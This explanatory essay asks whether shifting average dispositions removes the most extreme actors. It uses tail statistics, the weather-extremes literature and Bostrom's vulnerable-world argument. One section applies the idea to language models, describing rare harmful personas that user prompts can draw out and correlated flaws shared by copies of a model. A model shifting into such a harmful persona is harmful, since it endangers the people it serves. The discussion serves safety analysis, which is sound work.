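# Why shifting average values may leave the most extreme actors in place

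## The claim and the three things it can mean

Many efforts to prevent violence try to change the attitudes of a whole population. Schools run programmes against bullying, governments pay for campaigns against sectarian hatred, and AI companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to be polite and helpful. Any of these can improve the typical member of the population and still leave a few who are willing to do great harm. The claim that shifting average values does nothing about the worst actors may be right for some populations and badly wrong for others. It also combines several ideas that need separate tests.

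Suppose a city has one million adults, and a questionnaire could accurately measure how hostile each of them is to strangers. Each score represents a disposition, meaning how strongly a person leans towards a kind of act, in this case killing. The average score is 50, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of the adults score between 40 and 60.

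Suppose also that anyone who scores above 90 would kill a stranger given the chance. This threshold is four SDs above the average, and about 32 residents exceed it. They make up the tail, the part of a distribution beyond a high threshold. The base rate of willingness to kill, which is how common the trait is before anyone knows anything about a particular resident, is therefore about 32 in a million.

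Now a campaign lowers every resident's score by five points. The average drops to 45 and the SD stays at 10. About three people still score above 90.

The average contains almost no information about these people. If all 32 of the original group had moved away, it would have fallen by little more than a thousandth of a point. The number of people who score above 90 can also change independently of the number of killings, because a resident at 95 who never gets a weapon kills nobody.

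### Three claims

Write N for the size of the population, p for the share of it beyond the threshold before the change, and q for that share afterwards. "Shifting the average leaves the extremes in place" can then mean:

- The share claim: shifting the average hardly changes the fraction of actors in the extreme tail, so q/p stays close to 1.
- The remainder claim: even a large cut in that fraction leaves some extreme actors, so Nq is still one or more.
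- The harm claim: expected harm falls by less than the number of extreme actors does. If expected harm goes from H to K, then K/H is larger than q/p.

In the city, q/p is about 0.1. The campaign cut the number of people willing to kill by roughly nine-tenths, so the share claim is false there. The remainder claim is true, because three of them are left.

The harm claim depends on what those three can do. Suppose each willing killer has an even chance, independently of the others, of setting off a device that destroys the city. The city can be destroyed only once, so the expected harm depends on the chance that at least one of them succeeds. That chance is practically 100% with 32 killers and 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, with three. The number of killers has fallen by about nine-tenths, but the expected harm has fallen by only one-eighth. If the same people had knives instead, and each had an even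 chance of killing one person, expected deaths would fall from 16 to 1.5. Harm would then fall in proportion to the number of killers, and the harm claim would be false.

The share claim could be true in a different city. Suppose ordinary residents never come near a score of 90, and all 32 willing killers belong to a closed sect that no campaign reaches. This city's population is a mixture, meaning that it consists of two or more groups with different distributions. The campaign lowers the average by almost the same five points, but the tail does not move.

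| City | Willing to kill, before and after | Expected harm, before and after | Share claim | Remainder claim | Harm claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, city-destroying device | 32, then 3 | near-certain destruction, then 87.5% | false | true | true |
| Bell curve, knives | 32, then 3 | 16 deaths, then 1.5 | false | true | false |
| Unreached sect, knives | 32, then 32 | 16 deaths, then 16 | true | true | false |

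The remainder claim also depends on population size. A much stronger campaign that lowered the bell-curve city's average to 35 would leave an expected 0.02 people above 90, or about a one-in-fifty chance that the city has anyone above that level. The same curve applied to eight billion people would leave about 150. So the claim can be false for a city but true for the world, even if the distribution of dispositions is the same in both.

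An argument may depend on only some of these claims. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that changing people's preferences could protect a civilisation from cheap weapons of mass destruction. His doubt relies on the remainder and harm claims, so evidence against the share claim would not undermine most of his argument.

### What the population is for a language model

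A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, used to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of a text. To write a reply, a program picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. The "population" of one model is every reply its weights can produce, across all contexts and all the characters it can write as.

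Those characters come from pre-training, when developers adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. Good prediction requires some grasp of who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a forum discussion, which a model can continue well only by simulating the participants' goals, styles and dispositions. Such a character is usually called a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends is still one persona if their values stay consistent. Persona and situation together predict behaviour, much as a person's disposition and situation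 do.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea in a formula. Let c be the text so far, u the next utterance, and z the state of the speaker, including beliefs, emotions and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The formula amounts to picking a speaker who could plausibly have produced the text so far, then picking something that speaker would say. It describes human dialogue, and a pre-trained model approaches it only in an ideal limit of representative data and complete training. Still, it shows that such a model is a mixture in the same sense as the city with the sect. It also shows how a prompt narrows the range of possible speakers. A few demographic facts in c leave a great many possible, while a long life story leaves something near one individual.

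Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less so. They usually do this in stages. For OLMo 3, an open model that features in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), developers first had the model imitate good example replies, then trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Post-training aims to give the model one predictable voice. In the formula's terms, Kang and colleagues say that the personality in z largely stops depending on c. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's "persona selection model" is the hypothesis that post-training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the model's existing repertoire.

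Post-training corresponds to the campaign in the city, and the typical reply corresponds to the average resident. The tail consists of the rare replies, contexts and personas in which the model would do serious harm. Contexts are included because a model does not stay in the Assistant persona under all conditions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats the Assistant as one position among many character types, and says that deliberate prompting or certain kinds of ordinary conversation can move a model away from it.

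Another quantity, the elicitation probability, is the chance that a given query makes a model produce a specified behaviour. It has no everyday human equivalent. If a model answers a million queries and gives five harmful replies, every query may have had a five-in-a-million chance of producing one, or ten queries may have had a 50% chance each and the rest none. The average is the same in both cases, but finding and blocking the dangerous queries would help much only in the second.

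### Where the comparison with people fails

People are separate agents, so changing one resident's mind changes nobody else's unless the two of them talk. Each resident also goes on choosing and learning afterwards, including learning how to avoid the police. The personas of a model share parameters, so a single update to the weights can move all of them, for better or worse, and sometimes in ways far removed from the subject of the training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss cases in which narrow training on bad behaviour altered a model's broad character. Researchers at Anthropic have tried the reverse, training a model on conversations about ethical dilemmas and then testing whether it behaved better when acting by itself with software tools. A school programme has no comparable way to change every resident at once. This difference gives some reason to expect the share claim to hold less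 well for models than for people, though shared parameters do not guarantee that every persona moves equally far.

The 87.5% above assumed that each person's attempt succeeds or fails independently, so it doesn't apply to copies of a model that share a flaw. If 32 copies share a flaw that has an even chance of showing itself, half the time none of them acts and half the time all 32 do. The expected number is 16, the same as if each copy had an independent even chance of acting, but the harm is concentrated in the cases where all 32 act. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists the fact that errors can be duplicated across conversations among the reasons for a model to be cautious about acting on its own judgement.

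It is unclear how to count the actors. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which thing in a language model would be one individual, if anything is: the model in the abstract, the hardware running it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, or something tied to a persona. They think the single conversation and two persona-based answers are the strongest candidates and do not choose between them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that copies of one set of weights may not all form a single agent, because each copy's goals might concern only itself. For the claims here, it is practical to count whatever does the harm, usually a reply or a run of actions. But N then grows with use: if the share of harmful conversations stays the same, doubling the number of conversations doubles the expected number of harmful ones. A model can therefore go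 from "no remainder" to "some remainder" just because people use it more.

Which users encounter harmful personas is also not random. Unlike a resident, who has to be hostile already, a model may show a harmful persona because a user went looking for it, and the users who go looking come disproportionately from the extreme end of the human population. Claude's constitution addresses the variation among users by treating a reply as a policy. The model should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them, and it should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm.

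The comparison may also become less accurate over time. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the post by Marks and his co-authors, notes that post-training scaled up substantially during 2025 and raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like. If a model's harmful conduct came from goals it acquired in post-training, it would not fit the picture of a crowd of characters with a few bad ones left in it.

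### What each kind of evidence can show

The share claim can be settled mathematically for any assumed distribution. But at four SDs from the average, the answer depends almost entirely on which distribution human hostility follows, and mathematics can't determine that.

Health research helps with the missing part because investigators can measure a trait such as blood pressure or drinking in every member of a sample and track both the average and the tail. But the tails in such data contain a few per cent of people, and a pattern that holds for the most extreme one in twenty may not hold for the most extreme one in thirty thousand. Extremes are even harder to measure with attitude surveys. A poll of 2,000 residents of the invented city has about a 6% chance of including even one of the 32, and that person would have good reason to lie. Comparing polls with counts of attacks shows whether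 milder sympathies and violence rise and fall together, but weapons, policing and organisation also affect the number of attacks.

Records of homicide and mass killing count acts, which depend on both willingness and opportunity. Counts of the rarest acts are also very noisy. A country that expects three massacres a year will see between one and six in about nine years out of ten, so a real fall by half could go unnoticed for a long time. Randomised trials are better at isolating a cause, but a trial would need millions of participants to detect a change in a tail of 32 in a million, so most measure attitudes or common kinds of violence instead. Studies of access restriction (making weapons, materials or dangerous capabilities harder to get) are also relevant to the harm claim, because the restrictions change what extreme actors can do without changing their dispositions.

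A researcher can put the same query to the same language model weights a million times, retrain the model, and do it again, which is impossible with a human population. Researchers can therefore test the share claim directly for any behaviour common enough to appear in the test. The remainder claim is harder to test, because a model that never shows the behaviour in a million queries may still show it once in ten million, and a widely used model will get that many queries.

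## How the shape of a distribution decides what a shift in the average does

The campaign in the invented city lowered every resident's score by half an SD, and the number of people willing to kill fell from about 32 in a million to about three. That result assumes the scores follow a bell curve. A population with a different distribution can also start with 32 people beyond the threshold and still have 19 or even 30 of them there after the same shift.

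The outcome depends on the distribution's shape because a shift of half an SD brings back across the threshold only the actors who were less than half an SD past it. Nearly all the extreme actors in a bell curve are that close, but hardly any are in some other distributions.

### Four curves with the same starting tail

Let z be the distance from the average up to the threshold, measured in SDs, and let G(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies beyond that point:

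G(z) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−t²/2) dt, integrated from z to infinity

At z = 4 the share is 31.7 per million. Lowering everyone by half an SD has the same effect as moving the threshold out to 4.5 SDs, where the share is 3.4 per million. The ratio q/p of the share afterwards to the share before is therefore 0.107, a ninefold cut, and the share claim fails. For a shift of d SDs and a high threshold, the ratio is approximately

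q/p ≈ (z/(z + d)) × e^(−zd − d²/2)

The proportion of the tail that a shift removes depends mainly on the product zd, which grows with z, so the same shift removes a larger proportion when the threshold is more extreme. A shift of half an SD cuts the share beyond 2 SDs by a factor of 3.7, the share beyond 4 SDs by a factor of 9.3 and the share beyond 6 SDs by a factor of about 25. In a bell-curve population, the share claim is therefore most wrong for the rarest actors. The curve thins out faster and faster, so people just past a high threshold greatly outnumber people far past it. Those beyond 4 SDs exceed the threshold by only 0.23 SD on average.

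In an exponential distribution, each equal step outwards reduces the remaining share by the same proportion. If the SD is one unit, the share above x is e^(−x), and a shift of d gives q/p = e^(−d) at any threshold in the tail. A shift of half an SD leaves 61% of the tail in place, so 31.7 per million becomes 19.2, a substantial cut but far smaller than a ninefold one.

Statisticians say that a distribution has a heavy tail if its tail thins out more slowly than an exponential curve. The usual example is a power law. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, a paper on the number of links that nodes in a network have, describe its pure form, the Pareto distribution. The share above x is

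(k/x)^a

where k is the lowest value in the population and a is the tail exponent. Take a = 3 and k = 1. The average is then 1.5, the SD is 0.87, and 31.7 per million lie beyond x = 31.6. Lowering everyone by half an SD, or 0.43, multiplies the tail by (31.6/32.04)³, which is 0.96. The share falls from 31.7 to 30.4 per million, a cut of about 4%, so the share claim holds. In a power law the effect depends on the size of the shift relative to the threshold, and 0.43 is little more than 1% of 31.6.

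The lognormal distribution falls between the exponential curve and this power law. The logarithms of its values form a bell curve. The version in the table has an SD of 1 on the logarithmic scale.

| Distribution | Threshold, in SDs above the average | Average distance of extreme actors past it, in SDs | Extreme actors per million, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.0 | 0.23 | 31.7, then 3.4 |
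| Exponential | 9.4 | 1.0 | 31.7, then 19.2 |
| Lognormal | 24.5 | 7.3 | 31.7, then 29.1 |
| Power law, tail exponent 3 | 34.8 | 18.2 | 31.7, then 30.4 |

This comparison starts with the same number of extreme actors in each distribution, which puts the thresholds at very different distances from the average. Fixing the distance at 4 SDs instead makes the shift look more effective under the power law. About 8,200 per million then lie beyond the threshold, and the half-SD shift removes 22% of them. The shift also removes more under a steeper power law, cutting the original 31.7 per million by 20% when the tail exponent is 10. So knowing that a tail follows a power law is not enough to settle the share claim.

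Published exponents also need careful reading. Voitalov and colleagues distinguish the tail exponent from the density exponent, which is larger by one. The density is the height of the curve at each point. A density exponent of 3 corresponds to a tail exponent of 2, and a pure power law with that tail has an infinite SD, so "half an SD" has no meaning for it.

Mathematicians have a name for distributions in which the share claim holds at high enough thresholds. A distribution is long-tailed if, for any fixed shift y,

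(share above x + y) / (share above x) → 1 as x grows without limit

The lognormal and the power law satisfy this condition, while the exponential and the bell curve do not. Because the condition describes a limit, a long tail guarantees only that a given shift makes almost no difference beyond some high enough threshold. The threshold people care about may be much lower.

A heavy tail alone doesn't guarantee even that much. Voitalov and colleagues give a counterexample in which the share above x halves at x = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and stays flat in between. The tail thins out more slowly than any exponential, yet half of everyone above any of these values sits exactly on the next one. A small shift that moves such a cluster from just above a threshold to below it halves the tail, however high the threshold is.

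### Why many small causes need not produce a bell curve

The usual reason to expect a bell curve is that a trait like hostility has many causes, such as temperament, upbringing, friends and bad luck. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences approaches a bell curve, provided that each has a finite variance.

The theorem describes the middle of the distribution much better than the far tail. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) concerns sums of quantities with subexponential tails, a common kind of heavy tail found in the power law and the lognormal. Adding n such quantities makes the far tail n times as heavy but leaves its shape unchanged. Voitalov and colleagues explain that this happens because, when the sum exceeds some very large value, it is almost always because a single quantity did.

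Assuming a bell curve can cause a large error even when there are many influences. Suppose hostility is the sum of 100 independent influences, each following the power law with exponent 3. A histogram of the scores would look much like a bell curve near its centre. But a few thousand people per million would score more than 4 SDs above the average, instead of the 32 expected under a bell curve, mostly because one influence on them was enormous.

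Influences can also multiply. If each experience raises or lowers hostility by some percentage, the logarithms of the effects add up, and the result tends towards a lognormal distribution. When hostility has many small causes, a shift in the average can therefore remove 89% of the extreme actors if the causes add, or 8% if they multiply.

### A small group that the shift does not reach

Now return to the bell curve and add a separate group of extreme actors who make up one person in a million. Nothing the campaign does affects them. If e is their share of the population and d is the shift for everyone else, the total share beyond the threshold is

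(1 − e) × G(z + d) + e

The first part shrinks quickly as d grows. The second stays where it is, so the total can never fall below one per million.

| Shift in the average | Bell-curve group, per million | Total, per million | Separate group as a share of all extreme actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 32.7 | 3% |
| 0.5 SD | 3.4 | 4.4 | 23% |
| 1 SD | 0.3 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 1.5 SD | 0.02 | 1.02 | 98% |

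The share claim is false for the first half-SD shift, which cuts the total more than sevenfold. It is roughly true by the third shift, from 1 SD to 1.5 SDs, which removes only about a fifth of the people who are left. A government that extrapolated from its first campaign would expect far too much from its third.

Before the campaign, a researcher studying the city's extreme actors would find about 32 ordinary residents at the end of a continuum for every member of the separate group, and could reasonably conclude that extremists differ from everyone else only in degree. After a shift of 1 SD, that would be wrong about most of the extreme actors who remain. The claim that some will remain depends more on the size of the separate group than on anything about the bell curve. If one person in a million belongs to that group, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 of them.

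A separate group can also keep the tail in place even when the campaign reaches it. If 99.9% of people follow the original bell curve and the other 0.1% follow one with the same average but three times the spread, about 123 per million are beyond the threshold, and 91 of them come from the wide group. Lowering everyone by the same half-SD, including the wide group, reduces the total to 70 per million. That is a 43% cut, compared with a ninefold cut under the original bell curve alone, even though the campaign worked equally well on everyone.

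### Average against spread

So far every resident has moved by the same amount, which leaves the spread unchanged. An intervention can also change the spread, which matters more for extreme actors than a shift in the average does.

Write T for the threshold, m for the average and s for the SD. The share of a bell curve beyond the threshold is G(z) with z = (T − m)/s. Let g(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at z. If the average rises by a small amount, the tail grows at the rate

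g(z)/s

and if the SD rises by a small amount, the tail grows at the rate

z × g(z)/s

For a threshold z SDs above the average, a small change in the SD affects the share of people beyond it z times as much as an equal change in the average. This is because shifting the average moves everyone by the same amount, while widening the distribution moves people in proportion to their distance from the average. At 4 SDs, lowering the average by a thousandth of an SD reduces the share beyond the threshold by 0.42%, and widening the SD by a thousandth raises it by 1.7%.

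The derivation works for any distribution that keeps its shape while it moves and stretches, not only a bell curve. In the power-law population above, where the threshold is about 35 SDs out, a change in the spread affects the tail about 35 times as much as an equal change in the average. But both effects are weak there. Increasing the SD by 1% adds 2.9% to the tail, compared with 18% in the bell curve.

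The climate researchers Richard Katz and Barbara Brown proved the general result in 1992, in a paper on how a changing climate affects extreme weather. They used a measure they called relative sensitivity, which is the change in an event's probability for a small change in the average or the SD, divided by the probability itself. *On the importance of changes in weather variability for changes in extremes* (2013) summarises their theorem as showing that the more extreme the event, the more a change in variability matters relative to a change in the average. Meehl, Karl and colleagues (2000), in *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events*, add that a change in spread matters more than a change in the average only for events more than one SD from the average. The factor z gives the same limit, because it exceeds 1 only for those events.

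A modest widening can cancel a real improvement in the average. Suppose a campaign lowers the average by 0.2 SD but also increases the SD by 5%. The threshold was 4 SDs above the old average. It is now 4.2 old SDs above the new average, and 4.2/1.05 = 4, so exactly as many people are beyond it as before. The same campaign looks quite different at other thresholds:

| Threshold, in SDs above the old average | Per million before | Per million after | Change |
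|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 18,080 | −21% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,150 | −15% |
| 4 | 31.7 | 31.7 | none |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.37 | +28% |

An evaluator who tracked the most hostile 2% of the city would report a clear success, even though people beyond 5 standard deviations, who are too rare for any survey to count, would have become more common.

Weather records can show whether this happens in practice, since weather stations have measured temperature daily for more than a century. The results are mixed. *On the importance of changes in weather variability for changes in extremes* reports an estimate that rising variance accounted for about 25% of the increase in hot days in Western Europe, and about 40% in the central part of the region. It also cites an analysis which found that the 2003 European heatwave would have been extremely unlikely if only the average had changed. A recent increase in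 variability could explain the heatwave, but so could a temperature distribution that was never a bell curve. Other studies it lists found that the shift in the average explained most of the change in the frequency and length of heatwaves.

In some places, extremes have changed largely independently of the average. *Climate change is more than average* reports that extreme cold events in autumn became significantly more common in parts of the western United States, with no significant trend in the average temperature. Temperatures there also became more variable. In the southern High Plains, summer heat events increased because the distribution became more lopsided. *On tail trend detection* (2011) raises a similar possibility for daily rainfall and recommends studying extremes directly, by examining the probability of exceeding a high level.

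The average and the spread may also be hard to change separately. Meehl and colleagues point out that rainfall follows a skewed gamma distribution, in which a change in the average normally changes the variance too. The exponential curve is a special case whose SD equals its average when the lowest possible value is zero. If hostility had that shape, a campaign that halved the average without changing the shape would also halve the spread. The tail would then shrink far more than if everyone's hostility fell by the same amount.

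### When an intervention affects people unevenly

The campaign that lowered the average by 0.2 SD and widened the spread by 5% can also be described person by person. Let w be someone's distance above the old average in SDs. One rule that produces the result is

change in disposition = −0.2 + 0.05w

The campaign makes a typical resident less hostile by 0.2 SD. Someone 2 SDs above the average improves by half as much, someone at 4 SDs, near the threshold, doesn't change, and someone at 6 SDs becomes more hostile by 0.1 SD. This could happen because committed extremists skip the meetings, distrust the speakers, or treat an official appeal for tolerance as proof that the authorities are against them.

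A change in the SD is a poor warning sign of this, because the SD can barely change when people respond unevenly. Suppose a campaign lowers everyone below 3 SDs by half an SD and has no effect on the 1,350 people per million above that level. The average falls by 0.499 SD and the SD grows by about a quarter of 1%. An evaluator who put these figures into the bell-curve formula would conclude that 3.6 people per million remain beyond the threshold, when the true number would still be 31.7. No ordinary survey could distinguish this campaign from one that moved everybody equally, because the two differ only in their effect on about one respondent in 740.

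An intervention can also be more effective than the average suggests if people respond unevenly. If the average falls by 0.2 SD and the spread stays the same, the number of people in the bell curve's tail drops from 31.7 to 13.3 per million. If the spread also shrinks by 5%, it drops to 4.9 per million. Programmes that concentrate on the most hostile people could have this effect, provided those people respond.

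In the power-law population, a half-SD shift lowers the average by 29%. If everyone's disposition falls by the same absolute amount, the tail shrinks by 4%. If each person's disposition instead falls by 29%, the average drops just as much, but the tail shrinks by 64%, from 31.7 to 11.4 per million, because a proportional reduction lowers the highest dispositions the most.

A heavy tail does not by itself show that the average doesn't matter, because the numbers on a scale of hostility are partly a matter of convention. Replacing every score in the lognormal population with its logarithm produces a bell curve without changing any of the residents. Relabelling the scores also doesn't change which people the intervention brings back across the threshold. The shape of a distribution therefore settles the claim about shares only when combined with an assumption about how much the intervention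 moves people at each level.

The simplest assumption is that everyone moves by the same amount, which is close to the pattern that the epidemiologists Geoffrey Rose and Simon Day reported for traits such as blood pressure. But persuasion may well work differently from changes in diet.

### Why the middle of a distribution cannot reveal its far tail

The shape of a distribution's tails is hard to measure because most data come from the middle, and distributions with the same middle can have very different tails.

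Two hypothetical cities have identical distributions of hostility up to 3.5 SDs above the average, with 233 people per million beyond that point. In the first city, the bell curve continues, so 31.7 people per million exceed 4 SDs, and shifting the whole distribution down by half an SD cuts that number to 3.4. In the second, the tail beyond 3.5 SDs follows a power law with exponent 3, measured from the average, so 156 people per million exceed 4 SDs, and the same shift cuts that number to 109, a reduction of 30%. Before the shift, the second city also has about ten people per million beyond 10 SDs, where the first has nobody.

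In either city, a survey of 2,000 residents has a 63% chance of including no one above 3.5 SDs. In that case the answers contain no information about which city the respondents live in. With 100,000 honest respondents, the expected number beyond 4 SDs would be about three in the first city and 16 in the second, enough to tell these two cities apart. But another pair of cities could be identical up to 4.5 SDs and differ only above that.

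Voitalov and colleagues show this in general by constructing a distribution that is flat over most of its range, with a power-law tail containing only two values in every 10,000. Unless a sample is much larger than 5,000, it looks as if it came from a flat distribution with a hard upper limit. They also construct the reverse case, a power law with an eventual exponential cut-off, and small samples from it look like a true power law. One well-studied model of growing networks appears to produce a clean power law until the network has about 10¹⁷ nodes, though its tail isn't a power law in the long run. They conclude that no one can tell from a finite sample how likely it is that the underlying distribution has a power-law tail.

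That conclusion covers a very broad class of distributions, including ones that change their behaviour at any point, however remote. A researcher who assumes a specific formula, such as a pure power law or a bell curve, can estimate its parameters and test how well it fits. The uncertainty then lies in the choice of formula, which is hard even between two standard families. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, explain why it is difficult to distinguish exponential-type tails from power-type tails with popular methods, and why doing so takes particularly large samples.

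The shape of a distribution's tails is hard to determine even in finance, where markets produce a new observation every day. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* examines 100 years of daily returns on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of American share prices. In tests on artificial series of moderate length, a standard estimator could not reliably distinguish power-law tails from thinner ones. This was partly because volatile days tend to follow one another, so each observation adds less information than an independent one would. A survey would have the same problem if hostile attitudes spread between friends.

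Extreme value theory describes the largest observations in a sample without requiring knowledge of the whole distribution. As Meehl and colleagues explain, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample approaches one of only three types, depending on the shape of the upper tail. Meteorologists use this result to estimate the chance of events that occur once in 10 to 100 years. It is less helpful for judging the share claim, because the bell curve and the lognormal belong to the same type. Voitalov and colleagues note that estimators based on the theory cannot generally tell such light and heavy tails apart, yet in the comparison above the half-SD shift removed 89% of the extreme actors from the bell curve and 8% from the lognormal. Forecasts of a language model's rarest behaviour also have to extend a curve beyond the most extreme case on record.

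## How harm depends on the number of extreme actors who remain

The harm to expect from the extreme actors left after a campaign depends on their weapons as well as their number. In the invented city, the same campaign prevented a much larger share of the harm when the killers had knives than when each had a device that could destroy the city. The benefit of changing people's dispositions therefore depends partly on whether future weapons are more like the knives or the devices.

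### Separate damage and single successes

Suppose n actors each have a small chance r of carrying out a successful attack in some period. The expected number of successful attacks is m = nr. If each one kills h people and the attacks don't overlap, expected deaths are mh. Halving the number of actors then halves expected deaths, whatever the initial value of m.

Now suppose a single success destroys everything. Each actor fails with probability 1 − r. If they act independently, they all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−m) when r is small. The risk of destruction is therefore

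1 − e^(−m)

Halving the number of actors cuts this risk by the fraction 1/(1 + e^(m/2)), which is nearly one-half when m is tiny and nearly zero when m is large.

| Expected successes before halving | Risk before | Risk after | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically none |

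The claim about harm is true in every row, but the difference is too small to matter in the top row, where the expected number of successes is 0.1. There, removing half the actors reduces harm almost as much as it would if they had knives.

The value of m also depends on the length of the period. A world facing 100 expected successes in a century faces about one a year. Halving the number of actors leaves destruction within the century practically certain, but it doubles the expected wait from one year to two and cuts the first year's risk from 63% to 39%. The extra year is very useful if someone can build a defence in that time, but otherwise it makes little difference.

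Some disasters would happen only if many attacks succeeded. Suppose civilisation collapses after 300 successful attacks. If 1,000 attacks were going to succeed, halving them leaves 500 and civilisation still collapses. If 400 were going to succeed, halving them leaves 200 and it survives. In the second case, harm falls much faster than the number of actors, because the cut brings the number of successful attacks below the threshold for collapse.

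### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's case against relying on better preferences starts from a thought experiment. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard instead discovers a way to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard can't keep the secret for long, since other physicists would soon discover it too, and no government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from its territory. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people with grievances and people who "want to see what would happen" would then destroy many cities.

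Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. They need not work together, and none of them needs the ability to destroy civilisation alone. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Several hundred people might cause that if each destroyed one city, even for unrelated reasons. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which would mean more than 8,000 people today.

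Bostrom says that the existence of enough such people "almost follows" from the law of large numbers, given a small but appreciable chance that any randomly chosen person would want this kind of destruction. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumed chance, because the law implies only that a large population will contain close to the expected number of such people. If the chance were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the world would almost certainly have none. In support of his assumption, Bostrom cites the diversity of human character and circumstances. He also cites hackers who have attacked city services to extort money, though he concedes that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons.

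The number of extreme actors needed to destroy civilisation depends on the weapon. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction if a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. If the same team could produce a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. The people and their motives are the same in both cases, but it would take many bombs to do the damage that one release of the biological agent could do.

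### Where the 5 to 10 per cent comes from

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because it is uncertain how destructive a new technology would be. He suggests that a technology that let an average individual kill at least a million people might be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of actors needed for devastation would then be about equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude.

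He gives no calculation, but that assumption is enough for a reconstruction. Let n be the number of actors who would succeed, K the number needed for devastation, and a the lowest value K could have. Suppose the logarithm of K is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. Devastation follows whenever K is no larger than n. Halving the actors prevents it only when K lies between n/2 and n, a band whose width on the logarithmic scale is log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. The proportional cut in risk is therefore

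0.301 / (log₁₀ n − log₁₀ a)

If one actor might be enough and 1,000 exist, the dangerous range covers three orders of magnitude and the cut is 10%. The cut is 7.7% with 8,000 actors and 5% with a million, where the range covers six orders. The top of the range doesn't affect the cut as long as it is above the number of actors.

This result doesn't require a sharp threshold. If a single success is enough, and m, the expected number of successes, is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from a thousandth to a thousand, halving the number of actors cuts the average risk by 9%. If the range extends to a million, halving the number cuts the average risk by 5%.

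Larger reductions in the number of remaining extreme actors also lower risk by a smaller proportion. Across eight billion people, the half-SD shift of a bell curve would reduce the number beyond 4 SDs from about 254,000 to 27,000, but by the same arithmetic the risk would fall by only 18%. A small percentage cut in the risk of a very large harm can still be worth a great deal. If the chance of devastation were 20%, a 5% cut would lower it to 19%, saving at least 12 million lives in expectation on Bostrom's definition of devastation by deaths. Each further halving of the number of actors also removes the same absolute amount of risk as the one before, so ten halvings would remove practically all of the risk from 1,000 actors.

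### How much depends on the logarithmic scale

Bostrom says only that one should "arguably" spread the uncertainty this way, and he doesn't test the assumption against past technologies. The assumption matters a great deal, because if K were instead equally likely to be any number up to some maximum above n, halving the residual would halve the risk.

Between these assumptions are worlds in which the more destructive technologies are somewhat rarer. With 1,000 actors and a minimum of one, halving has these effects:

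| Technologies that need ten times as many actors are | Cut in risk from halving the residual |
|---|---|
| half as common | 3% |
| equally common (Bostrom's assumption) | 10% |
| twice as common | 22% |
| ten times as common | 50% |

The figure may be above 10%. Many tools let one person kill a few others, far fewer would let one person kill thousands, and no known tool lets an ordinary person kill everyone. If that pattern continues among weapons that can kill more than a million, technologies that need many actors should be more common than those that need one. Self-spreading weapons could make the figure lower, because one release of a pathogen might do as much damage as a hundred. If half of all devastating technologies needed only one success and Bostrom's assumption held for the rest, the cut from halving 1,000 actors would be about 5%.

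His own examples show that the estimate depends on the residual's competence as well as its size. Killing 15% of eight billion people means 1.2 billion deaths, so a technology that let each actor kill a million would need about 1,200 successes, and every other technology on his list would need fewer. If everyone in the residual succeeded, any of these technologies would bring devastation with either 8,000 members or 4,000, so halving the residual would achieve nothing. If only one in ten of the 8,000 succeeded, the 800 successes would fall inside the range and the cut would return to about 10%.

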